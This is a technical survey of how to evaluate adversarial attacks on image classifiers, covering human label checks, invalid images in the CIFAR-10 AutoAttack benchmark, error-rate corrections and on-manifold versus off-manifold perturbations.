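Raters can't scan all 1,000 ImageNet labels for every image, so they need a short list, and the options on it affect the result. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) reports a check of 5,400 images from an attack meant to work through a secondary part of the image, the carrier, and leave the main subject intact. Three people judged each image, choosing among the subject's category, the attack's target and two distractors. They chose the subject's category over 99% of the time. But they were asked for the primary subject, so a rater who also saw the target class could not report it. Choosing is also easier when the options look very different, so the list should include the classes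 closest to the original as well as the classifier's wrong answer.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses only ten visually distinct ImageNet classes, so people don't have to choose from a long list of labels. Six people labelled pictures overlaid with a geometric mask, 25 at each difficulty level, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every level. The comparison with the classifiers is fair because they had to choose among the same ten classes. The result is only weak evidence of how well people would do on a test with many similar classes, such as 130 kinds of dog.

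Asking people whether a picture looks altered doesn't establish whether its original label still fits. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people recognised perturbed images as perturbed more than 80% of the time at a pixel limit of 8/255, but a picture of a husky with obvious noise still shows a husky. The raters in the study by Fazlija and colleagues also judged only whether pictures looked modified. That paper describes the output of the Adversarial Content Attack as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, but the raters didn't have to name the objects in them.

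Online raters need screening too. Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people and got usable answers from 346. They first tested colour vision and comprehension, then included heavily corrupted pictures and pictures with written instructions to catch inattentive raters. Borji has released a study design that uses unaltered images for this purpose and drops anyone who gets too many wrong. Dropping those people also inflates the baseline, so it should come from a separate set of unaltered images.

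### Pictures with more than one correct label

If an attack changes a classifier's answer from "dog" to "sofa" on a photograph of a dog on a sofa, people checking the original label will confirm that "dog" still fits. But "sofa" fits too, so the evaluator also has to check whether the new answer is wrong.

Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 photographs right and an attack changes 200 of its answers. If 60 of the new answers name a second object in the picture, they aren't errors, and the attack success rate is 14% rather than 20%. An attack can also change a picture so that a second label fits. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains.

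One remedy is to remove such pictures beforehand. Fazlija and colleagues kept only validation photographs that showed exactly one ImageNet object and that their classifier labelled correctly with high confidence, which left 2,966. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes the crowded and difficult scenes that will occur in real use. The alternative is to collect every label that people accept for a picture and count an error only when the classifier's answer is not among them.

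Closely related classes cause a different problem. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examines 289,244 attacked images, each of which fooled a network other than the one used to make it. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the five most likely labels for the unaltered photograph. About 85% of the images made from photographs of dogs and their relatives got the label of another class in that group. A wrong label picked at random would fall in that group about 13% of the time.

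Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many of these successes are plausible misclassifications. But a plausible answer can still be wrong, as when a husky is called a malamute and the label list separates the two. A network's five most likely labels are also not a human judgement. The figures show that many successful attacks cause mild errors, but not how many of the images are invalid. For similar dog breeds, checking this may require raters who know dogs.

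*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and requires the attack to change the classifier's answer to a label in a different group. This avoids disputes about breeds. It doesn't help with the dog on the sofa, because "dog" and "sofa" belong to different groups. It also excludes real mistakes within a group, such as taking an ambulance for a sports car.

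### Invalid images in a standard benchmark

The best-known test of resistance to pixel changes uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes. Evaluators usually run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at the common limit of 8/255. They score the classifier's answers against the original labels, assuming that such small changes leave the labels correct.

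Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best classifier got 93.68% of the unaltered pictures right. Under AutoAttack it got 73.71% right and misclassified 2,629 pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those attacked pictures, choosing one of the ten classes and giving their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

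On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures they were shown. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right, which puts human accuracy at 90.46% over the whole test set. They had separately projected, from training runs of different sizes, that classifiers of this kind would level off near 90% however much computing power was used to train them. They attribute both limits to attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels, which make up roughly a tenth of the whole set.

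Their count of invalid images is somewhat lower. They accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the classifier, because the attack had drawn features of another class into the image. The others showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the classifier's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273), and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

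Some of the human error had nothing to do with the attack. The participants' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the unaltered ones wrong. Those errors, on around 300 pictures, account for about 3 of the 9.5 points by which human accuracy fell short of 100%.

Other features of the design hide invalid images. The labellers had no "none" option. Suppose an attacked horse looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each of the four labellers picks one of the two at random. There is an 11 in 16 chance that at least two will choose "horse", which is enough for the picture to count as valid. Nobody looked at the 7,371 pictures that the classifier got right, and some of those may also be invalid.

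The estimate also applies to only one classifier, because AutoAttack generates new images for each classifier it attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks fool people more often when they target a network trained to resist attacks. A weaker classifier may fail on perturbations that look meaningless to people, so it could have a higher error rate but fewer invalid images.

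In April 2026 the same classifier still held the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores answers against the original labels. A modified version had reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cut that to 73.10%, which put it 0.61 points, or 61 pictures, behind the original. About 727 pictures are invalid, so the order of the two classifiers could depend on pictures that have no right answer on the label list. The label checks from 2025 and 2026 described above used other pictures and other attacks, so they don't change the estimate for this benchmark.

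### Correcting the error rate

Suppose a classifier gets 26 of 100 attacked images wrong by the original labels, and a label check finds that 10 of the 100 images are invalid. The number of errors among the remaining 90 images depends on how many of the invalid images were among the 26.

| Invalid images among the 26 errors | Errors on valid images | Error rate on valid images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 of 90 | 17.8% |
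| 5 | 21 of 90 | 23.3% |
| 0 | 26 of 90 | 28.9% |

The true error rate lies between 16/90 (about 18%) and 26/90 (about 29%). Removing the invalid images raises the rate above the uncorrected 26% if at most two of them are among the errors, and lowers it otherwise. In general, with N images, E errors and I invalid images, of which J are among the errors, the corrected rate is (E − J)/(N − I).

The range comes entirely from not knowing J, so an evaluator can remove it by recording each image's label check alongside the classifier's answer. If checking every label costs too much, checking random samples drawn separately from the classifier's errors and correct answers will narrow the range.

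Bartoldson and colleagues checked all of the errors and none of the correct answers. By their rule, J is 727, and the error rate on valid images is 1,902/9,273, or 20.5%. If 5% of the 7,371 correctly classified images are also invalid, the rate is about 21.4%. If people checked a random 300 of those images and found none invalid, the invalid share of the whole group would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, and the corrected error rate would be at most about 20.7%.

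An attack success rate also excludes pictures the classifier got wrong before the attack (632 of the 10,000 here), so the evaluator needs to know how many of the invalid images were among them.

### Edits that change the label but not the answer

An invalid image can also hide an error. If an edit changes an image's correct label but the classifier keeps its original answer, a test that uses the original labels counts that answer as correct. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example if the change stays within the stated limit and people can give the image a new label. The second condition excludes the coloured noise that Borji produced.

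To make these pictures, the researchers took a handwritten digit and searched the training set for the digit of another class that came closest to it after a slight shift or rotation. They used that digit to guide the edit. One version of the attack limited the number of changed pixels, and successful edits changed about 25. Another limited how much each pixel's value could change, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

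Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Edit | Share of digits that got a new label from people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels changed, automated | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
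| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

All of the people agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two, so the edits account for the new labels. At the limit of 0.4, manual edits changed the label more than twice as often as automated ones. So when an automated search finds few label-changing edits, that is weak evidence that a limit is safe.

The classifier with a mathematical guarantee up to 0.4 gave the original label on 96% of the automated edits at that limit, but agreed with people on only about 60% of them. The guarantee that its answer would stay constant was correct, but it also applied to pictures whose correct label had changed.

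More resistance to pixel changes can make this failure worse. Suppose the smallest edit that turns a particular 3 into a 5 moves each pixel by at most 0.35. A classifier that is stable up to 0.2 can still switch its answer to "5" by the time the edit is complete, but one that is stable up to 0.4 has to answer "3" for the finished 5. A smaller limit would avoid the conflict for this digit, but changes of 0.3 could then fool the classifier on other digits without altering their true labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this problem has no easy fix in general, because a distance that always ranked same-label pictures as closer would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

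The problem also appeared at limits that should have been safe. Classifiers trained against changes of 0.2 did worse than an undefended network on label-changing edits of 0.3. On the automated edits at 0.3 that had changed people's labels, the undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size never did. That comparison uses only 21 digits, but every defence tested did worse than the undefended network on each kind of edit.

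Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to cues that predict the label in the training data and survive large pixel changes, but don't determine what a digit is. The number of bright pixels, for instance, predicts an 8 fairly well in this dataset. A classifier that resists pixel changes by relying on such a cue will miss a redrawn stroke. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the classifiers agree more with people, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

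An evaluator who finds edits that change the correct label should therefore score the classifier again on those images, using the labels people gave them. Discarding the images corrects the ordinary error rate but also removes the evidence of this failure.

### A ladder of evidence for claims about meaning

Some attacks are meant to change what a picture means to a model. Many of them target contrastive encoders such as CLIP, which turn pictures and captions into vectors and place matching pairs close together. The attacker alters a picture of a dog until its vector lies near the one for "teapot", then reports the closeness as evidence that the picture now means "teapot". This can easily overstate the attack's success, because the closeness is measured by the encoder under attack and is exactly what the attack optimises.

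*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, October 2026) separates five levels of evidence for such claims. Success at one level doesn't imply success at the next.

| Level | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| L0: target intent | The chosen target's place in a list or hierarchy of concepts | Whether the picture changed at all |
| L1: alignment in the attacked model | Closeness to the target in that model's vectors | Whether any other model recognises the target |
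| L2: recovery by independent models | Scores from tested outside classifiers | Whether people see the target |
| L3: downstream effect | Changed captions, answers or search results | Whether people see the target |
| L4: human grounding | A human study with a plan fixed in advance | Whether the meaning is universal |

Their experiments covered L1 and L2. They attacked six encoders, four of them trained to resist attacks, at limits of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255, with 300 pairs of pictures and targets in each condition. They evaluated the results mainly with ResNet-50, a classifier with a different design and training. They measured how much its score for the target rose relative to the other classes, then subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes, because an attack can disturb many scores at once.

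Yang and Zhou gave the measure a scale by blending source pictures half-and-half with real pictures of the target, and used the blends to set a reference level of 5.37 before the main experiments. No encoder's average reached that level. The highest was 5.24, for the attack-resistant encoder TeCoA at a limit of 64/255, a quarter of the full range. When they repeated the blending with other pictures, they got 4.65. Three averages fell between the two values, so they leave those undecided. At a limit of 4/255, every average was below 0.4.

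Alignment predicted these results poorly. At 64/255, ordinary CLIP reached an alignment of 0.49 and TeCoA reached 0.32, yet the judge placed the target among its top five classes for about 1% of the pictures made with ordinary CLIP and 29% of those made with TeCoA. Within each attack-resistant encoder, pictures that gained more alignment tended to gain more independent evidence, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.51, but within ordinary CLIP the correlation was about zero. Alignment scores can therefore help rank pictures from the same attack-resistant encoder, but not compare encoders.

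In an example at L3, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026, *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*) altered photographs so that a model that answers questions about pictures would describe a different picture. At 4/255, the model named the target object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there for 38% of the pairs. This is a serious failure of the model, but the attack had full access to it, and a language model scored the answers. The result doesn't show that people would see the target instead of the original object.

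The ladder measures whether the target has appeared. Human raters also need to check whether the original is still there, since a half-and-half blend may show both. An evaluator needs their answers to both questions before calling the model's new answer wrong.

### When a second model can stand in for people

A second model can accept a label that people would reject or reject one that they would accept. The first mistake is harder to notice because it looks like agreement. It is most likely when the two models learned from the same pictures or rely on the same cues.

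In Borji's experiments, how often a second network gave the original label varied widely between datasets. On pictures altered to keep the first network's answer, the second gave the original label for about 97% of handwritten digits, 36% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% of ImageNet pictures. As a check, the second network would have passed nearly all the digits, but its agreement with the first doesn't show whether the digits were still legible or both networks relied on the same leftover cue.

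Models used to check labels also often reject pictures that people can still recognize. On the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, GPT-4 failed to give the original label 1,469 times, while the average person failed 954 times. Checking with GPT-4 alone would have made the benchmark look much more flawed than it did to people. In Borji's experiments, plain noise of the same size as the attack lowered the second network's accuracy more than the attack did, to about 15% on CIFAR-10, so that network would reject noisy pictures whether or not people could recognize them.

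A model can catch crude edits and still miss subtle ones. Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether pictures looked modified. It correctly judged 96% of the real photographs and 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks, but only 29% of the images from the attack that people found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better on subtle edits, but testing them on obvious ones won't show whether they do. The automated check cost at most about $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for a human study.

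A model can reasonably stand in for human judges when it was not used in the attack, differs from the attacked classifier in design and training data, and has matched people's answers on a sample from the same attack. Yang and Zhou also tested their judge on clean pictures, blends and wrong targets before using it. A judge that does well on clean photographs may still fail on attacked ones. The same conditions apply to automatic filters that remove out-of-class images from generated benchmarks, and to checks on pictures edited through their captions, as in LANCE.

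People can also check samples of images that a second model has sorted. Suppose the model rejects the original label on 200 of 1,000 attacked images and accepts it on 800. People check 100 images from each group and find 60 invalid images in the rejected group and 3 in the accepted group. Scaling up to the full groups gives an estimate of 120 + 24 = 144 invalid images, from 200 human checks instead of 1,000. The 24 is less certain than the 120, because finding 3 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 0.6% to 8.5%, or 5 to 68 of the 800 accepted images. Any further checks should therefore go to the accepted group.

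## Testing whether a single image has left the data manifold

A picture can pass the label check and still be one that no camera would produce. Faint adversarial noise, for example, can leave a husky plainly a husky and still move the picture off the data manifold of real pictures. To test this, an evaluator needs to know where the manifold runs near that picture. For photographs nobody knows, so every measurement relies on artificial pictures or on an approximation, and the choice affects the answer. (Whether a whole set of test pictures has shifted calls for a different kind of test.)

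### Measuring distance and direction

The projection π(x̃) of an altered image x̃ is the point on the manifold closest to it, and the image's distance from the manifold is ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖. An evaluator who also has the original x can split the perturbation δ = x̃ − x into a tangent part, along the manifold, and a normal part, perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to ‖δ‖², so each part accounts for a fraction of it.

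Suppose images have only two pixel values and all real data lie on the horizontal axis. The perturbation δ = (0.1, 0.3) has a tangent part of length 0.1 and a normal part of length 0.3. Its squared length is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and the normal part, which points off the manifold, accounts for 90% of that. If the original image is at (2, 0), the altered image is at (2.1, 0.3). Its projection onto the manifold is (2.1, 0), so its distance from the manifold is 0.3.

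The split is exact here because the axis is straight and the original lies on it. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.1 ends 0.005 away from the circle, but a step of 1 ends 0.41 away. The split therefore suits small perturbations, while a large edit, such as a new background, requires measuring the distance to the manifold directly. Distance also has limits, because a point far from the manifold may have no single closest point on it. The centre of a circle, for example, is equally close to every point on the circle. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, use the standard term "reach" for the distance from a manifold within which the closest point is unique.

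An off-manifold share of 90% also has to be compared with chance. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, calculate that if a picture has n values and the manifold has k dimensions, random noise has on average k/n of its squared length along the manifold. For a one-dimensional manifold in the plane, that is half. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values and a learned manifold of 3,584 dimensions, it is 2.4%, which leaves 97.6% off the manifold. An attack with the same off-manifold share as random noise shows no preference for off-manifold directions.

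### Letters with a known manifold

The best-known evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold is in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018). They built a dataset, FONTS, with a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifts, shears, scales and rotates each one by a random amount to make a 28-by-28-pixel image. The manifold is known because it is defined as the set of images the program can draw.

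They trained small networks on between 250 and 40,000 of these pictures and attacked 1,000 test pictures with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To project an attacked letter onto the manifold, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that came closest to reproducing it. The closest match was almost always the original picture. The distance from the manifold was therefore nearly equal to the length of the perturbation, so the attack had moved the picture off the manifold almost at a right angle.

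No such program exists for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each picture by the flat space through that picture and its 50 nearest neighbours. They then used least squares to find the point in this space closest to the attacked picture. Attacks again moved pictures almost at a right angle to the space. A simpler argument doesn't require this approximation. Some background pixels in EMNIST never vary, so a picture in which one of them has changed has zero probability under the data distribution.

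The right angle is weak evidence about how attacks work. With the letter and typeface fixed, a FONTS picture can vary in at most six ways but has 784 pixel values, so random noise would also be more than 99% off that manifold. For the 50 neighbours, the figure is about 94%. The experiment shows that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that they leave it more than any other small change would. Because the typeface is fixed, a change toward another typeface would also count as leaving, even if the result was a good letter.

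Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors along the manifold, by moving a latent code within a limit instead of moving the pixels. Since such a move can turn a 5 into a 6, they put a condition on the true label:

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

For an adversarial image x̃ to pass the test, the classifier f must be wrong about it while the original label y remains the most probable one under the true distribution p. Nobody can compute p for real handwriting, so the test uses a separate generator trained for each class and relies on the generator for 5s to draw only 5s. Attacks restricted to images from these generators were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they made changes a person could describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

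Training on more pictures lowered both the test error and the success rate of these on-manifold attacks, and on FONTS and EMNIST the two closely tracked each other. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed with test error, except in networks trained on attacked pictures. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, the ability to classify new real pictures correctly. If so, more training data of the usual kind should reduce on-manifold errors but have little effect on ordinary adversarial errors.

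The link between on-manifold attack success and test error was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, where, according to the paper, the generated attacks weren't close enough to real mistakes. On photographs of faces, most of the on-manifold attacks did not look realistic, although their success rate still fell as test error fell. Test error is also an average over real pictures, while an attack searches around each picture for the worst case. A classifier with a 1% test error could therefore still have an on-manifold error close to most pictures.

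Theory doesn't settle whether an image has left the manifold, because the answer can follow from the assumptions. *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu, 2023) assumes that real images of different classes are at least 2λ apart, that the classifier labels every real image correctly, and that an attack moves an image by less than λ. A successful attack then can't produce a real image, because any real image that close to the original would share its class and be classified correctly, so the attack would have failed. The attacked image could still lie on the manifold, in a region that contains no real images.

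### Why small steps off the manifold work

Shamir and colleagues attribute the weakness to how classifiers learn. Training only rewards correct answers on the manifold, so the network's answers just above and below it are unconstrained. In their dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, first moves close to the whole manifold. It then forms shallow dimples, passing just below the training pictures of one class and just above those of the other. A tiny step off the manifold is then enough to change the answer for a cat photograph to "guacamole", even though every real picture of guacamole is far away along the manifold.

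Both phases are directly visible in two- and three-dimensional examples. For CIFAR-10, the evidence is indirect. The average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell quickly early in training and then stopped falling, as the model predicts.

To apply the split to real pictures, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and rebuild it. Slightly changing one number in the code moves the rebuilt picture in one direction along the learned manifold. The shares below are calculated from the average length ratios they report. The last column compares an attack confined to the learned manifold with an unconfined one.

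| Pictures | Tangent share of an ordinary attack | Tangent share of random noise | Distance needed along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.6 times as far |
| CIFAR-10 planes and cars | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.2 times as far |
| ImageNet goldfish and white sharks | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.7 times as far |

If classifiers were unusually weak in directions off the manifold, attacks should have smaller tangent shares than random noise, but this was true only for CIFAR-10. The longer distances add little evidence either. If the classifier's score changes linearly over such short steps, an attack with a tangent share of s has to go 1/√s times as far when it is confined to the manifold. This gives 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 for the three rows, close to the measured values. These figures fit a simpler explanation, that attacks leave the manifold because nearly every direction leads off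 it. They don't rule out dimples, but they are not strong evidence for them.

The pictures show a clearer difference. The tangent part of an attack on an 8 began to open its loops, making it look more like a 2. The tangent part of an attack on a plane turned the grass blue, as if the plane were a ship at sea. The normal parts looked like noise. A tangent change is therefore more likely to affect the label, so an on-manifold attack needs the label check more than an ordinary attack does.

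### Strong attacks along approximate manifolds

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) found on-manifold attacks easy, which seems to contradict Stutz and colleagues. Xiao's team attacked classifiers through the pixels and through the latent code of a generator that takes the class as input. The table gives the accuracy remaining under the strongest version of each attack, with the pixel attack first.

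| Classifier trained on | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 3.9% / 10.7% | 5.4% / 3.4% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Pixel attacks | 95.5% / 15.5% | 50.2% / 8.5% | 38.9% / 7.2% |
| Latent attacks | 2.1% / 96.8% | 3.2% / 26.7% | 0.0% / 27.5% |
| Both | 95.7% / 96.0% | 49.8% / 28.5% | 37.9% / 20.5% |

Xiao and colleagues say that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones against both normally trained and attack-trained classifiers. For normally trained classifiers, their figures support this only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two points. The large gap appears in classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks, which had almost no protection against latent attacks. Training on latent attacks gave no protection against pixel attacks either, so the two weaknesses are at least partly separate, as Stutz and colleagues would expect. Training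 on latent attacks also raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 78.1%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 78.9%. If on-manifold robustness were simply generalization, accuracy should have risen on both.

The two columns of attacks aren't matched in size. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by 8/255, and the latent attack could move the code by 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limit based on the quality of the generated pictures, which they acknowledge can be far from the originals. Only the class given to the generator preserves the label, so an unknown number of the errors may be on pictures that no longer fit it.

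Their other experiment avoids the mismatch in size. It keeps the usual limit on the length of the perturbation but restricts it to either the directions in which training pictures of the same class vary most or those in which they vary least. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 directions. An attack using the 500 most variable directions reduced a normally trained classifier's accuracy to 12%, one using the 500 least variable reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to about 5%. For a classifier trained against attacks, the paper reports accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% with 1,000 directions, but its text and heading contradict each other about which set lowered accuracy more.

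The 500 most variable directions only roughly approximate the manifold. They form a flat space for each class, whereas the manifold is curved, and that space has about four times as many dimensions as the CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues. Some of what Xiao and colleagues count as on-manifold would therefore count as off-manifold in the earlier experiment.

### Curves whose true label can be computed

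Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, removed both sources of doubt, the approximate manifold and the assumed label. Each of their Squiggles pictures shows one curve, and the task is to say whether it crosses itself. A program turns a latent code into 100 points, then uses those points both to draw the picture and to compute whether the curve crosses itself. The program can therefore recompute the true label after an attack changes the code.

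They trained a network on about 66 million of these pictures, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. They then attacked it along the manifold at nine sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest. The most damaging size lowered its accuracy to 94.8%. Larger attacks did less harm because they often changed the true label as well and could make the curve easier to classify. A pixel attack that was very hard to see lowered accuracy to 12.86%.

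This comparison is stronger than most because it doesn't depend on one arbitrary latent limit. At its most effective size, the on-manifold attack still caused about 94% fewer errors than the pixel attack. Kindermans and Staats also estimated how far each code had to move before the true label changed, which measures difficulty independently of the network's output. The label changed within the smallest distance they tried for about 6% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 53% of the pictures that the network got wrong without any attack. On-manifold attacks mostly succeeded on such borderline curves, which a person might also find hard to classify, while pixel attacks succeeded on easy and hard curves alike.

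In a further test, they trained the network on pictures with random noise, so that small pixel perturbations no longer led outside the training data. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They call this inflating the manifold. In the terms used here, it changes the reference distribution, since noisy curves are now ordinary examples. The result supports the view that most of the errors came from a lack of training just off the manifold. The remedy worked less well on larger pictures, though. Accuracy was 88.52% when the pictures were twice as wide and high and the attack was doubled to keep the change per pixel the same.

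### Where the disagreement comes from

In all of these experiments, ordinary pixel attacks mostly move images off the manifold. The number of errors that remain on it varies from one experiment to another, and at least four differences between the experiments could explain why.

The largest difference is probably the amount of data. Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as training sets grew, and Kindermans and Staats's network, trained on 66 million pictures of a narrow subject, is near the end of that trend. ImageNet has about a fiftieth as many pictures and covers a far more varied subject. A high on-manifold success rate on ImageNet could therefore be real and still be consistent with a low one on Squiggles.

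Generators also add flaws, and attacks tend to exploit them. Xiao and colleagues would count the resulting errors as on-manifold because the generator produced the images. The known manifolds of FONTS and Squiggles have no such flaws.

Kindermans and Staats found that larger latent moves changed the true label more often. If they hadn't recomputed the label, they would have counted the network's correct answers on those curves as errors. They also object that using a separate generator for each class assumes the classes have separate manifolds, but a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 can look the same. Under that assumption, the latent space doesn't include the true boundary between classes, so Stutz and colleagues couldn't check whether their on-manifold errors involved borderline cases.

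Finally, the attacks had different amounts of freedom, because latent limits aren't comparable between generators. The success rates Xiao and colleagues report are best treated as an upper estimate of the true on-manifold failure rate at the limits they chose. The Squiggles result is the cleanest measurement, but Kindermans and Staats themselves doubt that it carries over to photographs, which have ambiguous labels and far less data.

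### Perturbations that teach a classifier

If adversarial perturbations only pushed pictures into regions where the classifier had learned nothing, their patterns should have no bearing on real pictures, and a network trained on them should learn nothing useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this in the following way:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
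2. Perturb the picture slightly until a normally trained classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the perturbed dog "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

One version used random targets. The other based the target on the original class, so that every dog became a "cat". The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

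| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, a network that relied on what people see would score close to 0%, because it would have learned to label every dog a cat. The new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real cats.

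Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature. A feature f is a number computed from the image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so it tends to agree with the label. It is non-robust if small permitted perturbations can remove or reverse that agreement. Normal training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including ones people can't see.

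This is the strongest challenge to the idea that adversarial errors are just failures on unfamiliar pictures, but it doesn't show that the perturbed pictures stay on the manifold. Suppose each picture has a visible property a and a faint one b. Real cats are at (1, 0.1) and real dogs at (−1, −0.1), so the data lie on the line b = 0.1a, and b predicts the label perfectly. An attack on a classifier that relies on b moves a cat to (1, −0.1). About 99% of the squared length of that perturbation is off the line, but the new value of b is exactly that of a real dog. If such points are relabelled with the classifier's wrong answers, a network that learns from them to use b will classify every real cat and dog correctly, while one that learns to use a will get them all wrong. A picture can therefore be off the manifold because it combines real features in a way that never occurs in the data, and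 its distance from the manifold isn't enough to identify which feature caused the error.

Published replies narrowed the claim. Goh showed that the perturbations with random targets also carry a little of the target class's visible content, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. This content can't explain the result with fixed targets, where visible content would lead to the wrong answer. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A network trained on these perturbations did not learn to classify real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that useful non-robust features cause many adversarial errors.

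Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment without appealing to features. In their account, the attack moves every picture to the other side of a dimpled boundary, and the new network fits its own boundary to the displaced pictures and their new labels. This new boundary ends up close to the original, so the new network gets real pictures right. They regard the two explanations as complementary, but leave open why attacks carry over between networks of different design. Ilyas and colleagues have evidence on that point. Across five network designs, the original attacks more often fooled those that learned more from the relabelled pictures.

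In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments from both sides of the exchange on CIFAR-10. Training on relabelled images gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. When the perturbations were designed not to transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

To measure how common each kind is, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output on the original picture with their average output on the attacked one. They divided the difference by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack also shifts the copies' output to the new class, and a value near 0 means it exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. At a limit of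 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on a normally trained network scored below 0.10. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. For a network trained to resist attacks, the share at 8/255 was still 36.6%.

A check that needs less computation separated the attacks in a similar way. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured attacked pictures, ordinary attacks kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while attacks built not to transfer reverted to the original label 85.7% of the time. An evaluator can run either check without knowing the manifold, but neither measures an image's distance from it. For example, the cat at (1, −0.1) would fool every copy that relies on b, even though it is off the line.

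### What diffusion models add

An autoencoder trained on planes and cars gives a crude estimate of where photographs lie. Diffusion models, trained on far more varied pictures, give better estimates through their score, the direction in which the probability of a slightly noisy picture rises fastest. For example, if data are spread along the horizontal axis with a standard deviation of 1 and we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score at the point (0.1, 0.3) is about (−0.1, −30), which points almost straight down to the axis.

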